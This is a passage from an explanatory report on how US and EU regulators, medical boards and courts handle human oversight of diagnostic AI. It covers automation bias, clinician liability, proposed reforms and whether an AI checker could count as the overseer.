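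The FDA revised its reading of the exemption on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency issued the first version without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of that size. The guidance is not binding, but it tells developers what to expect. In the current version, the FDA (2026) lists four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

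1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and published guidelines.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

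A program that looks for bleeds on CT scans is a medical device because it analyses an image, however carefully a radiologist reviews its output. Software that advises patients directly is also a device. But a program that reads a general practitioner's notes and lists possible diagnoses could be exempt. If it is, no regulator has tested its accuracy beforehand, and the doctor's review has to make up for the missing test.

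To make independent review possible, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software works, what data they used and how well it performed in validation studies. The software should also show which patient information it relied on and which was missing. For the 78-year-old who may need a blood thinner, for example, it could name the guideline it applied and warn that the record contains no recent kidney test. The physician could then order the test before deciding.

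The FDA says urgency makes two kinds of automation bias more likely: following incorrect advice, and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. It therefore doesn't exempt software for time-critical decisions from device regulation. A program that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours is regulated as a device, though one that estimates a patient's long-term risk may be exempt. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

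This rule depends on the type of decision, not on how much time the clinic's schedule allows. A doctor with two minutes to review a routine recommendation may have no more chance to check it than a colleague in an emergency. In one of the FDA's examples of exempt software, the user is simply "expected to have sufficient time and training". The physicians in the first Pakistani trial had both, and those given flawed advice still did worse than the others.

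Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA also does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that names a single diagnosis, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program may name one diagnosis from a patient's symptoms, vital signs and blood tests when the alternatives are "highly improbable", as long as a clinician reviews and finalises it. But part of what the clinician is supposed to check is whether the alternatives really are improbable. If the program names pneumonia and leaves out a clot in the lung, the doctor has to think of the clot unaided.

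The FDA adds that some developers may need to test whether clinicians can use the information as intended. A developer could include wrong recommendations in such a test and count how many the clinicians reject. Without such a test, good labelling shows only that clinicians could check the recommendations.

### What the European Union requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for *high-risk* systems, a category that includes many medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market, must do. They must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people who oversee it must be able to:

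- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

The AI Act explicitly names automation bias, which is unusual for a statute. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal implications in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. They argue that the Act concentrates on providers and so does not deal adequately with the design and working conditions that cause the bias. They also question whether making people aware of it is enough. The Pakistani trial, whose physicians were all trained, gives them some support.

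Hospitals are usually *deployers*, the organisations that use the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, report serious incidents, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must keep any system logs they control for at least six months.

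The two articles cover most of the conditions that van de Sande and colleagues set for meaningful oversight. The exception is time, which neither mentions. A court might decide that "necessary support" includes it, but hospitals remain free to organise their own resources. So a hospital could appoint a well-trained radiologist, give her full authority to overrule the AI, and send her 150 scans to check in five hours.

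A regulator could still read the word "effectively" in Article 14 as requiring a check that works. If tests showed that clinicians missed most of a system's errors, the regulator could argue that nobody was effectively overseeing it. Much will depend on the technical standards that spell out how companies can comply. Laux and Ruschemeier want those standards to draw on research into automation bias. A standard could, for instance, require providers to measure how many planted errors clinicians catch.

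Article 14 has one stricter rule, which applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, but not to systems that diagnose cancer. The deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

#### When the duties begin

None of these duties applies yet to diagnostic AI. They were due to start for some high-risk systems in August 2026, but a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them just before that date. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates:

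- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, a list that includes software for emergency triage;
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

The amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations used to have to ensure that people who work with AI understood it well enough, but now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

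Medical devices came close to leaving the AI Act's high-risk rules. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade body, reports that the European Parliament wanted to move all AI requirements for such products into the laws on each type of product. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted to keep the AI Act's requirements alongside device law, and it prevailed. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* concludes that AI-enabled devices and laboratory tests fall under the Act's high-risk rules.

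That could change before 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which contains the amendments, lets the Commission limit particular AI Act duties where device law protects people equally well. The Commission has also proposed a broader change. Medical devices would no longer face the high-risk duties by default, and specific duties would apply only if the Commission imposed them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that Parliament's health committee supports removing duplicate requirements but also wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. Neither the proposal nor the committee's position is law.

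Older systems may be exempt for much longer. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin must comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private clinic could therefore buy a scan-reading tool in 2027 and still be using it in 2031 without anyone having to meet Article 14, provided the developer had not significantly changed its design.

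The World Health Organization cannot impose such duties, but it advises governments that do. Its *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2021) says that people should remain in control of medical decisions. It recommends human supervision before and after an algorithm enters use, with patients and clinicians involved in evaluating it. This supervision covers more than approving each diagnosis. A hospital that tested an AI on its own patients and then audited the results would be following part of the recommendation, even if doctors did not review every case.

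### The physician's responsibility

In the United States, state medical boards license doctors and can discipline them. Their national association, the Federation of State Medical Boards, adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), a policy that makes the physician ultimately responsible for the use of AI. Law360 quotes the federation's view that a physician who fails to apply human judgement to any AI output violates their professional duties. Akin Gump's *Federation of State Medical Boards Outlines Guidelines for Physician's Use of AI* (2024) adds that the policy treats AI as a supplement to medical decision-making and advises against chatbots that replace human contact with patients.

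The policy is not binding by itself, according to JD Supra, but the boards behind it have the power to act on it. The New Mexico Medical Board (2025), for example, says it will continue to hold doctors responsible for the care they provide, whatever technology they use.

Read literally, the federation's rule requires judgement as well as a signature, and a radiologist who approves a report without looking at the scan has applied none. But a board can see a signature much more easily than judgement, and it will rarely have reason to investigate unless a patient has been harmed. A careful doctor who misses a single serious error may therefore have to defend herself, while the board is unlikely to contact one who has signed carelessly for years without a complaint.

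The policy also assumes that a physician is in charge, but companies are testing how much diagnosis and prescribing AI may do. In May 2026 the FSMB (2026) announced a working group on AI tools that perform clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision. The group will draft recommendations or model guidelines for the boards.

### How jurors judge a doctor who overrules the AI

A patient who sues an American doctor for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor gave worse care than a reasonably competent colleague would have given, and that this caused the injury. Both sides can use an AI's output as new evidence about what a competent doctor should have noticed.

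In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 adults to judge an invented lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. They randomly varied what participants learned about an AI. The table shows roughly what share sided with the patient.

| What the AI did | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
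|---|---|---|
| No AI was used | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants judged it more harshly when the AI had been right. When the AI had made the same mistake, they were about as critical as when there was no AI.

Telling participants the AI's error rates also affected their verdicts. In the brain-bleed case, when participants learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share who sided with the patient fell from 73% to about 49%. When the AI had also missed the bleed, and participants learned that only 1% of the scans it cleared contained one, the share fell from 50% to about 34%. A hospital that records its AI's false alarms may therefore help its doctors defend a reasonable override in court.

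In an earlier experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended the standard treatment, participants were more forgiving of doctors who followed it than of those who didn't. Rejecting an unusual recommendation and giving the standard treatment instead gave doctors no similar protection.

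Both experiments used short written cases. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case with one another, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. Even so, doctors may act on what they think a jury would decide.

#### The incentives to follow, override and sign

Suppose an AI marks possible bleeds on 50 scans, and a radiologist is 98% sure that each mark is a false alarm. On average, one of the 50 patients has a bleed. If she orders a second scan for everyone, 49 patients have an unnecessary scan, but they are unlikely to sue. If she dismisses all 50 marks, one patient may be seriously harmed, and his lawyer can show that the AI had found the bleed. She therefore reduces her own legal risk by following the AI every time, whether or not that is best for the patients as a group.

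When the AI finds nothing, a radiologist still has a legal incentive to accept its result, though a weaker one. If she searches the whole scan herself, she may find a bleed that the AI missed. But if she misses it too, the AI's clean result may help her defence, especially if the AI is known to be very accurate. So as the AI improves, she has less legal reason to do the unaided search that would catch its rare misses.

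Fear of liability can also make doctors more careful, but mainly when they have the time to check and the authority to choose their tools. A doctor with neither can reduce her legal risk mainly by agreeing with the AI and writing a note that makes it look as if she thought the decision through.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a person in a moral crumple zone takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. Toro-Tobon and Abulibdeh make a similar criticism of clinician review as hospitals practise it today. The criticism applies most clearly to an employed radiologist who did not choose the software or set her own caseload, and less well to the owner of a private practice who bought a tool without asking how it had been tested.

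### Four proposals

#### Rules that do not depend on the clinician

Price wants regulators to eventually evaluate medical AI as a tool that must work without constant supervision. If a tool is safe only when a clinician reviews its output well, its safety varies from place to place. The same software might do little harm in a teaching hospital, where specialists have time to question its output, and a great deal in an underfunded rural clinic.

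Applying this reasoning to American law would undermine the exemption for reviewable software. Developers would need evidence that a program that suggests diagnoses is accurate, even if it explained every recommendation clearly. They can already supply that evidence for a narrow task, such as checking for diabetic eye disease, but mostly can't for open-ended diagnosis. The change would therefore keep some useful programs away from doctors for years, or limit them to a few conditions.

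#### Liability for institutions

Abulibdeh would shift liability towards the organisations that design and deploy AI. The economic case is that these organisations decide how much a check costs and how well it works.

For example, suppose AI errors that get past review injure ten patients a year at a hospital, and compensation averages $500,000 per patient. Suppose also that giving radiologists more time to review would cost $1 million a year and prevent three of those injuries, saving $1.5 million in compensation. If the hospital paid all the compensation, it would save $500,000 overall. If the radiologists' own insurers paid 80% of it, the hospital would save only $300,000 in compensation and lose $700,000 overall, so it would have a financial reason not to give radiologists more time.

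The effect would be smaller where hospitals already insure the doctors they employ. A hospital might also respond by forbidding its doctors to overrule the AI if its lawyers thought overrides were hard to defend. Such a ban would protect patients only if the AI were more accurate than the doctors' overrides.

The EU is moving some liability to developers. Its revised directive on defective products treats software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured patients will be able to claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence. They will still have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the harm, which is difficult if a doctor reviewed and approved the output.

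#### Authority that follows evidence

Under the American Medical Association's 2026 framework, an AI's authority depends on the strength of the evidence supporting its use. On that principle, a model tested only on written cases might be allowed to suggest diagnoses, while one that matched clinicians' results in a trial with real patients might be allowed to act on some of its diagnoses.

This principle is more flexible than requiring a physician to approve every output, and more cautious than trusting a high test score. But it works only if the evidence comes from the arrangement proposed for the AI. For example, Utah's results with a physician reviewing every prescription renewal can't settle whether to remove the physician. The principle is also hard to reconcile with the view of the association's head, John Whyte, that physicians have to be in the loop. If authority depends on evidence,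 strong enough evidence could justify removing the physician from some decisions.

#### Decisions that a physician must own

Parsons and Rodman, writing in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026, hold that no AI, however accurate, can take ownership of a treatment decision. Their position concerns who must answer to the patient, so better AI test results cannot refute it. Even when two treatments are equally sound medically, a patient may want someone to take responsibility for recommending one.

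However, a physician can be responsible for a treatment decision without rechecking everything it rests on. Doctors treat dangerous potassium levels every day based on a laboratory machine's result, without repeating the analysis themselves. Under FDA rules, the software that calculates the potassium level is a regulated device, while the result is ordinary medical information for a doctor to use. An AI diagnosis might one day reach doctors in the same way, tested by a regulator and monitored by the hospital. The doctor would still decide with the patient what to do.

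The comparison between an AI diagnosis and a potassium level is limited because a potassium level is one measurement, and a doctor who doubts it can repeat the test. A diagnosis often depends on what someone asked the patient and how the patient answered. Until an AI can reliably gather and weigh that information, a physician who is responsible for the treatment has good reason to question the diagnosis too.

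### Could an AI count as the overseer?

If the law accepted one AI's check of another as oversight, hospitals could meet their duties without a clinician's review. The answers below are inferences from the wording of each rule and the reasoning behind each proposal.

| Rule or proposal | Could an AI checker count as oversight? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption | No | A health professional must be able to review the recommendation |
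| FDA device authorisation | Possibly | The agency could assess the AI and its checker as one product |
| AI Act, Article 14 | No | Only natural persons can be overseers |
| FSMB's 2024 policy | No | The checker's verdict is another AI output that needs human judgement |
| Price | Yes, in principle | The two systems could prove themselves together without a clinician |
| Abulibdeh | Not as a replacement | AI should remain one input to clinical deliberation |
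| American Medical Association's framework | Only with strong evidence | No published trial has shown that an AI can replace the clinician's check |
| Parsons and Rodman | For the diagnosis, perhaps | A physician would still have to own the treatment |

An AI checker can still be used under the stricter rules. Article 14 lets providers build oversight measures into the system, which could include a second model that flags doubtful answers for the radiologist. The flags would help her decide where to look, but she would remain the overseer.

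Device authorisation is the clearest way to allow an AI check without a clinician's. The FDA could require the developer to test both models together on patients whose diagnoses are known, and count the errors that both miss. If the pair did well enough, the agency could authorise it for a defined group of patients, as it did with the eye device. The results would include the mistakes the models share, so nobody would have to assume that they fail independently.

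If a second AI system replaced the clinician's check, it would be harder to say who answers for an error. When a radiologist approves an AI reading that missed a bleed, the patient knows whom to sue and which board to complain to. If two AI systems clear the scan, the patient may have a claim against the hospital or the developer, and they may blame each other. A medical board could do little unless a physician had chosen or supervised the systems, because boards discipline licensed people.
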